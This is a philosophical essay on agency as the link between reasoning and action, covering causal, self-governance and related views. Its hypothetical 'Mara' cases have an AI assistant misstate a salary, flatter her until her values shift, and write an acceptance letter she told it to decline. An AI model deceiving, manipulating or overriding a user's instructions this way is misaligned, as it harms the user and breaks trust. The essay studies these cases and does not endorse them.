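# Agency as the link between reasoning and action, and how AI can disrupt it

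## What the link between reasoning and action is

Agency is the capacity to act intentionally and for one's own reasons, and the exercise of that capacity. Someone who reads a timetable, chooses the 8.15 train and walks to the station is exercising it. If she slips on ice along the way, her body moves, but the fall is not something she does. Philosophers have written about this difference since Aristotle, and psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists now use the word "agency" in their own ways. AI systems have made the subject practically important because they influence what people decide and carry out some of those decisions for them.

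*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) is a guide for people who design algorithms to the reasons why influencing a person may be unethical. Its title is an acronym for five families of reasons: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (serving interests other than those of the person influenced). Agency requires that the person intend the action and that the action result in part from the person's reasoning. To reduce agency is therefore to "disrupt the link between an agent's intentions or reasoning processes" and what the agent does.

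The phrase "in part" in this definition rightly sets a low bar, since nobody acts from reasoning alone. The word "or" means that the link can fail in more than one place. Reasoning may fail to shape the intention, or the intention may fail to shape the act.

Both conditions come from the standard conception of agency, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, owes its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It holds that whatever a person does, she does by doing something she meant to do, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. In a stock example, a person turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. She did not mean to alert anyone, but alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". The conception leaves open how reasons connect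 with the act, though most of its defenders add that the reasons cause the act in the right way.

The link does not require conscious thought each time. Davidson considered a cook who adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste, without attending to why. On Davidson's account, the cook acts intentionally if he would have reasoned his way to adding the spice had he been aware of the attitudes that moved him. Few philosophers would accept that all action could be like this, but the example shows that acting without deliberation (weighing considerations to settle what to do) does not always mean the link has failed.

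Some philosophers reject the standard conception of agency. They hold that a person can start an action for no reason and with no prior intention. In their view, agency comes from the power to initiate action, so an account based on reasons leaves out its source.

### Agency and three neighbouring terms

Writers often use "agency", "autonomy" and "self-determination" interchangeably. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, for example, defines autonomy as a capacity for self-determination or self-governance. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, doubt that a canonical definition of agency is worth looking for. They treat agency as a bundle of capacities, including decision-making, planning and learning, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. "Autonomy" in their list means using the other capacities without outside control, so a driverless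 taxi has a fair amount of it. For people, it is more helpful to use the words more narrowly, and a few cases show how they differ.

An addict who would rather resist her craving still exercises agency when she finds the money, calls the dealer and crosses town to meet him, because she does all of this intentionally and for a reason. But she lacks autonomy, which is governing herself by values and motives that are her own. Addiction and brainwashing are the favourite examples of lost autonomy in the philosophical literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), though philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in them.

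Self-determination means settling one's own beliefs, aims and conduct. It is also a legal right, and the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have proposed a right to mental self-determination. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) reports one of their examples, in which a restaurant spikes its drinks with an appetite stimulant. A diner who then orders dessert does so on purpose and because she is hungry, but the restaurant has partly determined what she wants. In psychology, self-determination is tied to a need for autonomy. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) lists autonomy as one of three innate psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness. Deci and Ryan (2008) distinguish autonomous motivation, which involves acting with a sense of volition and choice, from controlled motivation,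 which involves acting under pressure and demand.

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) defines the sense of agency as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. This feeling can be mistaken. Pedestrians have it when they press the button at a crossing, although a survey in New York found that most such buttons do nothing and that timers control the lights. People can also act without it. Moore quotes a patient with schizophrenia who said that his fingers picked up a pen but that he did not control them.

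A person who gives an instruction to a computer falls somewhere between these extremes. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two experiments on such instructions. In the first, participants pressed a key and the computer responded by speaking a command in a synthetic voice, which led to a further outcome. The second was a game, with outcomes that meant more to the players. The experiments measured the feeling of agency indirectly, using the known tendency of people to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Participants showed this sign of agency for the computer's first response but not for the final outcome. When asked afterwards, though, they judged that they had caused the final outcome, provided it was meaningful and their command had been specific. Key presses and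 games are very different from letters and contracts, but the result is still a reason not to use the feeling of agency to judge the state of the link, since participants' feeling and considered judgement differed about the same event.

### Four stages, and four ways to accept a job

Anscombe and the early Davidson, following Aristotle, described acting for a reason as acting on a short argument, in which one premise gives the person's goal and another her view of how to reach it. Many philosophers now add intentions as a separate element because intentions, unlike beliefs and desires, hold a plan in place over time and guide the act. In the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, to decide is to form an intention, usually with the aim of settling a practical question. Research on chatbots has also separated intention from the next step, carrying it out. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun,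 Taranova and Wang, 2026), a study of 22 adults who talked with a companion chatbot over a month, treated intention and execution as separate dimensions of agency and kept autonomy apart from both.

Put together, these give a path with four stages:

1. beliefs about the facts, including what would follow from each option;
2. judgments of value, meaning what matters and how much;
3. the formation of an intention, the settled commitment in which deliberation normally ends;
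4. execution, the steps that turn the intention into a completed action, whoever or whatever carries them out.

In practice, people move back and forth between these stages, such as when they go back to check the salary after they have half decided. But we can still use the stages to identify where an influence enters.

Suppose Mara is offered a job that pays 60,000 a year, only a little more than she earns now, and would take up most of her evenings. She would give up those evenings for 80,000 but not for 60,000, so by her own reasoning she would decline. She uses an AI assistant while deciding, and then accepts the offer. This could happen in any of four ways.

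1. *False fact.* The assistant's summary of the offer puts the salary at 80,000. Mara believes the figure, weighs it against her evenings and accepts.
2. *Shifted value.* For weeks the assistant's replies have praised her ambition. By the time she decides, she ranks her career above her evenings. She knows the true salary and accepts.
3. *Skipped decision.* She asks the assistant what to do. The answer is to accept, and she follows it without weighing anything.
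4. *Swapped letter.* She decides to decline and has the assistant write the letter. The letter accepts the job. She glances at it and sends it.

Each version enters the path one stage later than the one before, and each ends with Mara in a job she would have turned down. Under SHAPE's definition, it does not readily follow that each version broke the link.

The swapped letter is the clearest break between reasoning and action. Mara's reasoning led her to intend to decline the job, but she ended up accepting it. Like the person who flips a light switch and unknowingly alerts a burglar, she acted intentionally in sending her reply, but with a result she did not intend. Her case is worse, though, because she had specifically decided against accepting the job.

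Both of SHAPE's conditions hold in the case of the false fact. Mara intends to accept, and she accepts because of her reasoning, which is sound but starts from a wrong number. Anyone who says this breaks the link has to explain why a misprint in the employer's own letter would not break it too. The shifted value raises a similar difficulty. Teachers, friends and novels change what people care about, and nobody thinks this disconnects all their later choices from their reasoning.

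How to judge the skipped decision depends on how little "in part" can mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy, a person who forms any intention must treat her own judgment as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's advice. Mara may have judged that the assistant is usually right and that she should do what it recommends, much as a patient does when taking a doctor's advice. If she did not judge even that, and accepted the recommendation the way people click through a cookie notice, then her reasoning contributed almost nothing. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues observe that people sometimes choose to have less agency because it helps them reach a goal, as when they follow a recipe. That comparison is limited, because the cook picked the dish, whereas Mara let the assistant pick it.

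A changed outcome cannot be the test of whether an influence reduces a person's agency. A friend who points out an overlooked clause in the contract might change Mara's decision as surely as the assistant does, but Mara's reasoning would then be better connected to the facts. SHAPE comes close to counting every influence that changes what a person does as a loss of agency. It states in one place that being influenced into an action reduces agency at least over the decision whether to perform it. But SHAPE defines influence as any action by one agent that causes a change in another, which includes giving a good argument.

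### SHAPE's five accounts against its own definition

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe five things that reducing agency might amount to: removing options, imposing conditional costs or offers, influencing without consent, bypassing reason, and being irresistible. They warn that the five probably overlap. Some also fit the definition better than others.

Their example of a removed option is an autonomous vehicle that will not take a certain route. Suppose the driver prefers the coast road, learns that the car refuses it, and picks the motorway. She has less choice, and she may have a complaint, but she still reasoned about the remaining options and did what she concluded she should do. If she had selected the coast road and the car had taken the motorway anyway, the journey would not have matched her intention, just as the outcome does not match Mara's in the swapped letter example.

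The mismatch is clearest when someone threatens a penalty for refusing. A mugger tells a woman to hand over her wallet or he will stab her. She believes him, values her life above the wallet, decides to hand it over, and does. All four stages work. The mugger relies on this, since his threat would fail on a victim too drunk to follow it. He wrongs her by forcing a terrible set of options on her, and in Deci and Ryan's terms her motivation is controlled. Her self-determination suffers, but her agency, as defined here, stays intact. (Terror can stop a person from thinking, which does break the link, but most threats do not depend on that.) Offers also work through a person's reasoning. SHAPE notes that employers may generally use salaries to influence people to work for them, and the 60,000 in Mara's offer is this kind of influence.

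Lack of consent is a different kind of failing. SHAPE includes it because the influencer may be ignoring a decision the person has already made. This is disrespectful, but it need not affect how her reasoning leads to her action. Douglas and Forsberg doubt that giving someone a persuasive argument infringes her mental integrity, even if she never agreed to hear it and it changes her mind considerably. They also compare two baristas, one who slips a mild antidepressant into a customer's coffee and another who slips in a mild asthma drug. Neither customer consented, so consent cannot explain why the first act seems to Douglas and Forsberg more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. They attribute the difference to the antidepressant's interference with the mind. Consent also doesn't guarantee that the link between reasoning and action stays intact. A patient may agree to sedation and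 then, while sedated, say yes to questions she has not understood.

Bypassing reason comes nearest to the definition, since it means influencing what someone does without going through her capacity to weigh reasons. SHAPE's examples vary in how well they fit. They include withholding information, flooding people with irrelevant detail, appeals to fear, and the "truth effect", by which people come to believe a statement because they have heard it often. Withholding the true salary from Mara would leave her ability to weigh reasons intact but deprive her of a relevant fact. Repetition plants a belief without evidence, but she then reasons from it as she would from any other. In both cases the influence interferes with the first stage while the other three run normally, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to count as bypassing reason. An implanted electrode that moved her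 finger to the send button would count without dispute.

Irresistibility, the last of the five, measures how strong an influence is, not the route it takes. Flattery and seduction, SHAPE's examples, can be hard to resist, but so can a bank statement. A woman who reads that her account is empty cannot help believing it, yet if she cancels her holiday as a result, the link between her reasoning and her action is intact. SHAPE also draws on a better distinction, from the philosopher John Martin Fischer. On Fischer's view, moral responsibility requires "guidance control", which is control over the mechanism that steers one's behaviour, but not the ability to have done otherwise. The mugging victim has no acceptable alternative but keeps guidance control, while the woman with the electrode in her head has lost it.

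This does little to weaken SHAPE as a checklist of ethical concerns, because a designer who threatens users or takes away their options is accountable for that whether or not any link was broken. Under the definition, disrupting the link between reasoning and action reduces agency. But the definition doesn't specify what that link consists of, so we can't use it to settle the first three of Mara's cases.

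### Four views and four questions

Philosophers have offered four kinds of answer. On the causal view, the link holds when a person's reasons cause her action in the right way. On the self-governance view, she must also act from motives she endorses, which the reluctant addict does not do. Defenders of the history view consider how she acquired those motives, so they have the most to say about Mara's weeks of praise. On the relational view, people exercise agency through other people and tools, and a letter that an assistant writes can be as much Mara's act as one she types herself, if they have the right kind of arrangement.

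These views differ on four questions. The first is whether people notice when the link is broken. Some philosophers treat covertness as the mark of manipulation, and Mara notices nothing in any of the four cases while it is happening. The second is whether shaping someone's reasoning breaks the link or only changes the reasoning that it connects to action, as the false salary and the praise seem to do. The third, raised by the skipped decision and the swapped letter, is whether a delegated action carries out the person's decision, and what to say when she delegated the decision too. The fourth is whether the person's later approval settles the matter, for example if Mara loves the job a year later and is glad she took it.

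## The causal view: one's reasons cause the action in the right way

On the causal view, an action is intentional when the beliefs, desires and intentions that make sense of it also cause it. Davidson put forward the modern version in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes the view as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

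The essay made two central claims. The first is that we explain an action by citing a "primary reason": a desire, or some other favourable attitude, together with a belief about how the action would satisfy it. The second is that this pair of attitudes also causes the action. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it, but he goes only because of the haircut.

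The haircut and the soda make the trip equally reasonable, so reasonableness alone can't explain why Larry went. Davidson thought that a person acts because of a reason only if that reason caused the action. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) quotes his point that someone can have a reason for doing a thing, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it".

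Someone who follows an assistant's recommendation may afterwards give excellent reasons for the choice. On the causal view, those reasons connect her to what she did only if they helped to produce it. Her own account may not show whether they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants seemed to give reasons that could not have caused what they did. That research had serious methodological problems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and Nisbett and Wilson did not conclude that reasons never cause actions.

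Davidson's opponents included A. I. Melden, who argued that reasons could not be causes. Melden held that causes and effects must be logically independent, but that an intention and the act are logically connected, since a movement counts as intentionally signalling a turn only if the driver means to signal. Davidson replied that the connection lies in how we describe the events, and that events described this way can still be cause and effect. For example, the sun causes sunburn, even though we call a burn "sunburn" only if the sun caused it.

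Some philosophers still explain actions by their goals rather than by causes. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. On their account, health was her reason if she would have eaten it even if it tasted dull, but not if it were unhealthy. They disagree with Davidson about what makes claims about a person's reasons true, but in practice both sides can look for the same evidence about what the person would have done without the reason.

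Davidson revised his theory in two ways that affect Mara. He first thought that intending would be easy to explain in terms of acting with an intention. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he writes that he was wrong and that intending came to seem more basic. The philosopher Michael Bratman's work shows why a desire and a belief are not enough to make someone act. A person may want clean teeth and believe that she must go to the dentist to get them, yet not go for months because she has not yet formed the intention to.

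Davidson also came to hold that the reason with the most causal strength need not be the one the person thinks best, so on his view the link between reasoning and action does not guarantee that people act on their best reasoning. Suppose Mara judged that she should decline, but flattery tempted her into accepting. She would be acting against her better judgment, but still intentionally and for a reason.

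### When the cause takes the wrong route

Being caused by the right reasons is not enough to make a movement an intentional action. Davidson himself described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief make sense of his letting go and cause it, but letting go was not intentional, or really something he did at all.

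In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, the causal chain goes wrong at a later point. A nephew intends to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew intended the death and caused it by driving, which he did on purpose, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

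Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains. The climber's case involves basic deviance, because the fault lies between his state of mind and the movement of his body. The nephew's involves consequential deviance, because he controls his body but the result comes about by coincidence.

An assistant could easily produce a coincidence like the nephew's. Suppose Mara decides to decline the job, the assistant writes an acceptance, and the employer's spam filter deletes it. The employer hears nothing and takes her silence as a refusal. Mara's intention started the chain of events, and she ends up without the job as she intended, but only by luck. So an outcome that matches a person's decision doesn't prove that the decision was carried out.

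Philosophers usually handle consequential deviance by requiring that the result come about roughly as the person planned. The nephew's plan did not involve hitting a stranger, and Mara's did not involve a spam filter. Basic deviance is harder to handle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists several proposals, none of them standard. Two are especially useful for thinking about delegated tasks.

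Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop argued that genuine action requires sensitivity, meaning that a different state of mind would have led to a correspondingly different movement. The climber's movement fails this test. If the rope had been stickier, he would not have adjusted how he released it, and if he had noticed a safety latch at his hips, his hands would still have slipped.

Harry Frankfurt thought it a mistake to look only at what happens before an action, since a person who is acting guides the movement while it is under way. Someone typing a letter can notice a wrong word and change it at any point until she sends it. When an assistant drafts the letter, her guidance pauses after she gives the instruction and resumes only if she reads the draft. Mara glanced at the swapped letter too briefly for her guidance to resume.

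None of this has produced an agreed definition. In 1963 Davidson hoped to find sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he later gave up on this. Some philosophers take the failure as a sign that action cannot be defined in terms of mental states and causation at all. The lack of a definition matters less than it may seem for judging when the link between reasoning and action breaks. The cases of the climber and the nephew are puzzling because we can already see that something has gone wrong, and the proposed repairs identify two things to check: whether the result would have varied with the intention, and whether the person could still correct it.

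### Anscombe and the letter one has not read

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) starts from what a person knows about their own action. It defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. In her best-known example, a man is working a pump that supplies a house with poisoned water. He is moving his arm to work the pump, and he is working the pump to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same activity in a way that he understands. If he replied that he had not known he was pumping water, the question "Why?" would not apply, and he would not be pumping water intentionally.

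On this account, people know what they are doing without observing it. A woman writing on a board does not need to read the words to find out what she is writing, although her eyes do help. Haddock's *Knowledge Aided by Observation* quotes Anscombe's remark that observation is "merely an aid, as the eyes are an aid in writing".

Anscombe compared this knowledge with a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong. If the shopping list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in what the man did. An intention is like the shopping list because it sets the standard the action has to meet.

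Mara's swapped letter fits this comparison closely. Her decision to decline corresponds to the list and the letter she sent to the contents of the basket, so the mistake is in the letter. If someone had asked her, as she pressed send, why she was accepting the job, she would have said that she didn't know she was. So she was intentionally sending a reply, but not intentionally accepting the job. Reading her sent mail an hour later would not change this because, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe's question also fails to apply when a person knows what she is doing only because she has noticed it.

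One of Anscombe's examples suggests that a person can meet her standard while delegating. A man directs a project that he cannot see, and he knows what is being done because he has ordered it. By the same reasoning, Mara would know that she was declining, even without looking at the letter, if the assistant had written what she asked for. But Anscombe also asked how this could be knowledge if the workers do not carry out the orders. In the case of the swapped letter, the assistant has not written what Mara asked for, so she has only a false belief about what she is doing.

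Davidson thought that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. He imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies, without any confidence that he is succeeding. If the man is making ten copies, Davidson argued, he is doing so intentionally. Defenders of Anscombe answer that it depends on whether he can check the copies and try again. If he can, he may well know that he is making ten copies, because a person can be making something she hasn't finished. If he has only one attempt, his success would depend too much on luck to be intentional.

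A case from the philosopher John Schwenkler is harder to answer this way. A man fills a cistern, knowing that several of the cisterns around him are broken but not which ones. His happens to be sound. He controls what he is doing and does it for a reason, though he can only say that he thinks he is filling it. Mara could be in a similar position with an assistant she knows is unreliable. If it drafts a proper refusal this time and she sends it unread, she doesn't know that she is declining, but it would be strange to deny that she declines on purpose.

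Davidson's condition was weaker. It required only that a person know what she is doing under at least one description that makes the action intentional. That seems the better rule for delegated tasks, because people routinely rely on helpers who might fail. The choice makes no difference in the case of the swapped letter, since Mara did not accept the job intentionally on either Anscombe's view or Davidson's. For Anscombe, this is because Mara did not know she was accepting it, while for Davidson it is because none of her reasons explains an acceptance.

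### A simple measure of control

The idea of sensitivity suggests a way to put a number on the last part of the link, from intention to outcome. The following measure is only an illustration. Change the person's intention, hold everything else fixed, and see how far the probability of the outcome moves. For Mara's reply:

control = P(an acceptance goes out, if she intends to accept) − P(an acceptance goes out, if she intends to decline)

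A score of 1 means the outcome always follows her intention, and 0 means her intention makes no difference. The figures in the table are invented.

| How Mara's reply goes out | P(acceptance), if she intends to accept | P(acceptance), if she intends to decline | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types it herself | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| The assistant follows her instruction 19 times in 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
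| The assistant always writes an acceptance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The assistant always writes the opposite | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

An assistant that always writes acceptances would satisfy a person who wanted the job, because she would get what she intended, but she would have no control over the result. User satisfaction could therefore be high even if users had no control.

The control score describes an arrangement as a whole, so it cannot settle a single case. Mara's score is 0.90 with the assistant that is right 19 times in 20, but when the assistant is wrong, her letter is just as wrong as it would be with a score of zero. The score also misses basic deviance. The climber would probably have held on if he had not wanted to be rid of the other man, so a similar score for him would be high. To detect the deviance in his case, we would have to vary the details, for example by asking whether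 his grip would have loosened slowly if he had wanted to let go slowly.

### How strong the link ordinarily is

Nobody's intentions control their behaviour perfectly, with or without AI. Psychologists have measured how much control intentions do have, and the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change people's intentions and then observe what they do.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 such experiments, each of which randomly assigned participants to either a treatment that significantly strengthened an intention or a comparison group. On average, intentions differed between the groups by 0.66 standard deviations (d = 0.66), a medium-to-large effect, and behaviour differed by 0.36, a small-to-medium effect. So the change in behaviour was a little over half the size of the change in intention.

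Even this may overstate the effect of intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 studies whose treatments barely changed intentions (d = 0.07) but still changed behaviour (d = 0.20). Some of the treatments must have worked in another way, perhaps by making people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. However, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects.

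Later reviews found similar but widely varying results. Across 11 experiments on physical activity, a change of 0.45 in intentions came with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. Across 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. Conner and Norman also describe a study in which stable intentions predicted behaviour far better than unstable ones, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.27.

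Most of the shortfall comes from people who mean to act and don't, whom researchers call "inclined abstainers". Sheeran and Webb (2016) review the reasons in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. Some people forget. In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants failed to carry out an intended act after a delay of just five seconds, and 24% failed when something else divided their attention. Others miss a brief opportunity, have second thoughts, or fall back on habits triggered by familiar surroundings.

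Planning helps people do what they intend. An "if-then plan", or implementation intention, specifies when a person will act and what she will do. For example, "If it is seven o'clock and I have finished dinner, then I will write to the employer." *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that such plans improved goal attainment by d = 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated and rehearsed the plan.

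These plans work partly by making the response automatic. The person lets a cue start the action instead of deciding at the time. She gives up some control but becomes more likely to do what she intended. This is a reason not to equate automatic behaviour with a broken link between reasoning and action. An assistant that reminded Mara to send her refusal could strengthen the link in a similar way.

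The figures also give a fairer baseline for judging AI systems. Much of this research concerns exercise, diet and other things that take repeated effort, and Sheeran and Webb note that people carry out easy intentions more reliably than difficult ones. Many people who fail to keep up an exercise plan that an assistant wrote for them would have failed anyway. But sending one letter is easy, so ordinary human weakness is a poor explanation if people who use an assistant often fail to send the reply they decided on.

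### Libet, Wegner and the role of conscious intentions

A more radical doubt is that conscious intentions never cause action. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked participants to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. A signal called the readiness potential, which typically precedes voluntary movement, began about 350 milliseconds before the participants were conscious of the wish to move. Libet concluded that people do not consciously initiate their movements.

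The philosopher Alfred Mele and others reply that the conclusion does not follow even if the measurements are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that other readings fit the evidence equally well and leave conscious intentions with a causal role. For instance, the early brain activity might cause a conscious intention, which in turn causes the movement.

Libet's task was also unlike a decision about a job, because participants had no reason to move at one moment over another. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that random fluctuations in brain activity settle the timing in such a task only because no evidence or reasons constrain it, and their tests supported the model. Mara has a salary and her evenings to consider, so we can learn little from Libet's result about how she decides.

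The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that conscious intentions preview our actions but don't cause them. His evidence came from cases in which people feel that they are acting when they are not, or act without the feeling. Mele and other critics answer that these mismatches are compatible with intentions usually causing actions. Someone who presses a disconnected crossing button is wrong to feel in control of the lights, but pressing a doorbell still usually makes it ring.

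The experiments on intentions and plans are a more direct reply. When researchers randomly assign people to a treatment that strengthens an intention, behaviour tends to change too, and asking people to form an explicit plan changes it further. This makes it hard to believe that people's intentions have no influence on what they do, though it can't show that consciousness itself is the cause, since an unconscious process might underlie both the intention and the act.

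### What the causal view implies for Mara

On the causal view, the swapped letter is the only one of Mara's four cases in which the link is clearly broken. Her reasons caused her to intend to decline, and that intention caused her to ask for a letter and send it. But the letter was an acceptance, which she hadn't planned and had no reason to send. If the assistant would have written an acceptance whatever she asked, she had no control over the answer. If it made a rare mistake, the arrangement was generally sound but failed this time.

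In the skipped decision, Mara's reasoning and action can be linked even if she reasons very little. If she wanted a good outcome and believed that the assistant gives good advice, that desire and belief caused her acceptance and explain it. Even wanting to get the decision over with would count as a reason. The theory requires no minimum amount of thought, so it can't distinguish someone who trusts an adviser after careful thought from someone who follows whatever appears on the screen.

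The false salary is less simple because Mara, like the person who turned on the light and alerted a burglar, acted intentionally under one description and not under another. She intentionally accepted the job, but she did not intentionally accept a job at 60,000. This captures part of what is wrong, because the description that mattered most to her is one under which she did not mean to act. But the same would be true if she had misread the offer herself. Her belief and desire still caused the acceptance in the normal way, so on the causal view, the fault lies in her information and not in the link between her reasons and her action.

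The causal view gives even less reason to object to weeks of praise. Mara knows the salary, wants the career more than the evenings, and accepts the job for that reason. Had she wanted the evenings more, she would have declined. Under the theory, it doesn't matter how she came to want what she wants or whether she is glad to want it. An addict who crosses town to meet her dealer also acts for her reasons in the way the theory requires, which is one reason some philosophers complain that the causal view leaves out the agent.

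## The self-governance view: acting from motives one stands behind

Defenders of the self-governance view accept that the addict's desire for the drug caused her to cross town to meet her dealer, but they point out that she wishes it hadn't. In their view, people govern themselves only when they act from motives they stand behind. They disagree about what standing behind a motive involves, so they also disagree about Mara.

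### A desire about one's desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay that appears in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as to smoke or to work, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. He calls the first-order desire that moves a person to act her "will", so someone can have a will that she doesn't want.

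Frankfurt thinks that taking sides among one's desires requires a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. Merely wanting to have a desire is a weaker attitude. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he can't.

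He compares three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to prevail. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him do it. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires prevails. He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants this craving to move him to act. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

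On this account, a person stands behind a motive when she wants it to move her to act. She fails to act from such a motive if some other desire moves her instead, as happens to the unwilling addict. She can also lose the ability to stand behind any motive if her second-order desires conflict so badly that she no longer prefers either side. Standing behind a motive doesn't require much thought. Frankfurt allows that second-order volitions can be capricious, and that some people are kind when they want to be, without planning or effort.

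The willing addict shows that standing behind a motive is different from controlling it. Suppose we adapt the earlier measure of control to ask how much less likely he would be to take the drug if he wanted his craving to fail. He would be just as likely to take it, so his score is zero, the same as the unwilling addict's. His will is not free, since he would have it whatever he wanted. Frankfurt's essay nevertheless concludes that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he wants the craving to prevail, which makes the will his own.

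### Values in place of higher-order desires

Watson (1975), one of Frankfurt's main critics, objected in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is simply another desire. Adding it to a conflict between first-order desires only increases "the number of contenders". A person might care as little about her second-order desires as the wanton addict does about his first-order ones, and appealing to a third-order desire would only raise the same problem again.

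Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one of her desires, which leaves no question to settle at any higher level. Watson found this arbitrary, because it seems to mean only that the person refuses to go any higher. And if the commitment is what matters, the higher-order desires are unnecessary, since she could commit herself directly to a course of action. Watson thinks people usually do this. Someone considering a job asks whether it is worth taking rather than which of her desires she would like to act on.

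Watson's alternative depends on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet while seeing no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Such desires need not be sudden or violent. A woman raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married.

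For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. Together with her factual beliefs, these values produce her judgments about what to do, all things considered. She stands behind a motive when it comes from her values, and she loses self-governance when something moves her independently of them. She can reject any particular value, but only by relying on her other values. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no point of view from which to reject anything. Watson hopes this stops the regress.

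Watson borrows from decision theory to explain the role of values, and the same idea helps to separate Mara's cases. In decision theory, a person scores each possible outcome of an action, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Suppose Mara gives the loss of her evenings −6 points, and the job itself 3 points at a salary of 60,000 or 9 points at 80,000. (The figures are invented.) If she is certain of the salary, the sums are:

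- 3 − 6 = −3 at the true salary, so she should decline;
- 9 − 6 = +3 at the false salary, so she should accept;
- 8 − 6 = +2 at the true salary, if weeks of praise have added 5 points to the value she places on her career.

A false claim changes which outcome she expects, while praise changes the scores. In both cases, she acts on her own total. The failure Watson describes would occur if her total were still −3 and she accepted anyway because a craving for status was stronger than her judgment.

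### The search for the agent

David Velleman argued in 1992 that the causal view leaves out the person. In what he named the "standard story" of action, a person's attitudes cause her body to move, but she herself does nothing. He objected that the attitudes do not "add up to the agent's being involved" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), since it always seems possible for her to disown them.

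Besides addiction, Velleman considers cases in which the motive is unconscious. *Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks, 2004) discusses one. Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but they quarrel and part in anger. He later realises that he had already resolved to end the friendship, and that this had sharpened his remarks. The resolution caused what he did and makes sense of it, but he took no part in carrying it out, at least not in the way that people normally do.

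Velleman did not think Watson's values could supply what was missing, because people can feel alienated from their values too. Someone who steps back to assess an attitude cannot use that same attitude to assess it. So he looked for a motive that never comes up for assessment, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When Mara weighs a salary against her evenings, this desire adds its force to the side with the better reasons. She couldn't suppress the desire without also suppressing her capacity to be an agent.

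On this account, a person stands behind a motive when her desire to act in accordance with reasons supports it. She does not stand behind a motive that takes effect without that support, as the grudge against the friend did.

Speaks raises two criticisms. First, Velleman may have changed the subject, since the standard story was never meant to describe only the fullest kind of action. Second, his proposal is ambiguous. Someone who stopped wanting to act for some reason or other would plausibly no longer be an agent, but that desire doesn't favor either of two motives when both supply reasons. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could favor one of them, but people can lose that desire and still act.

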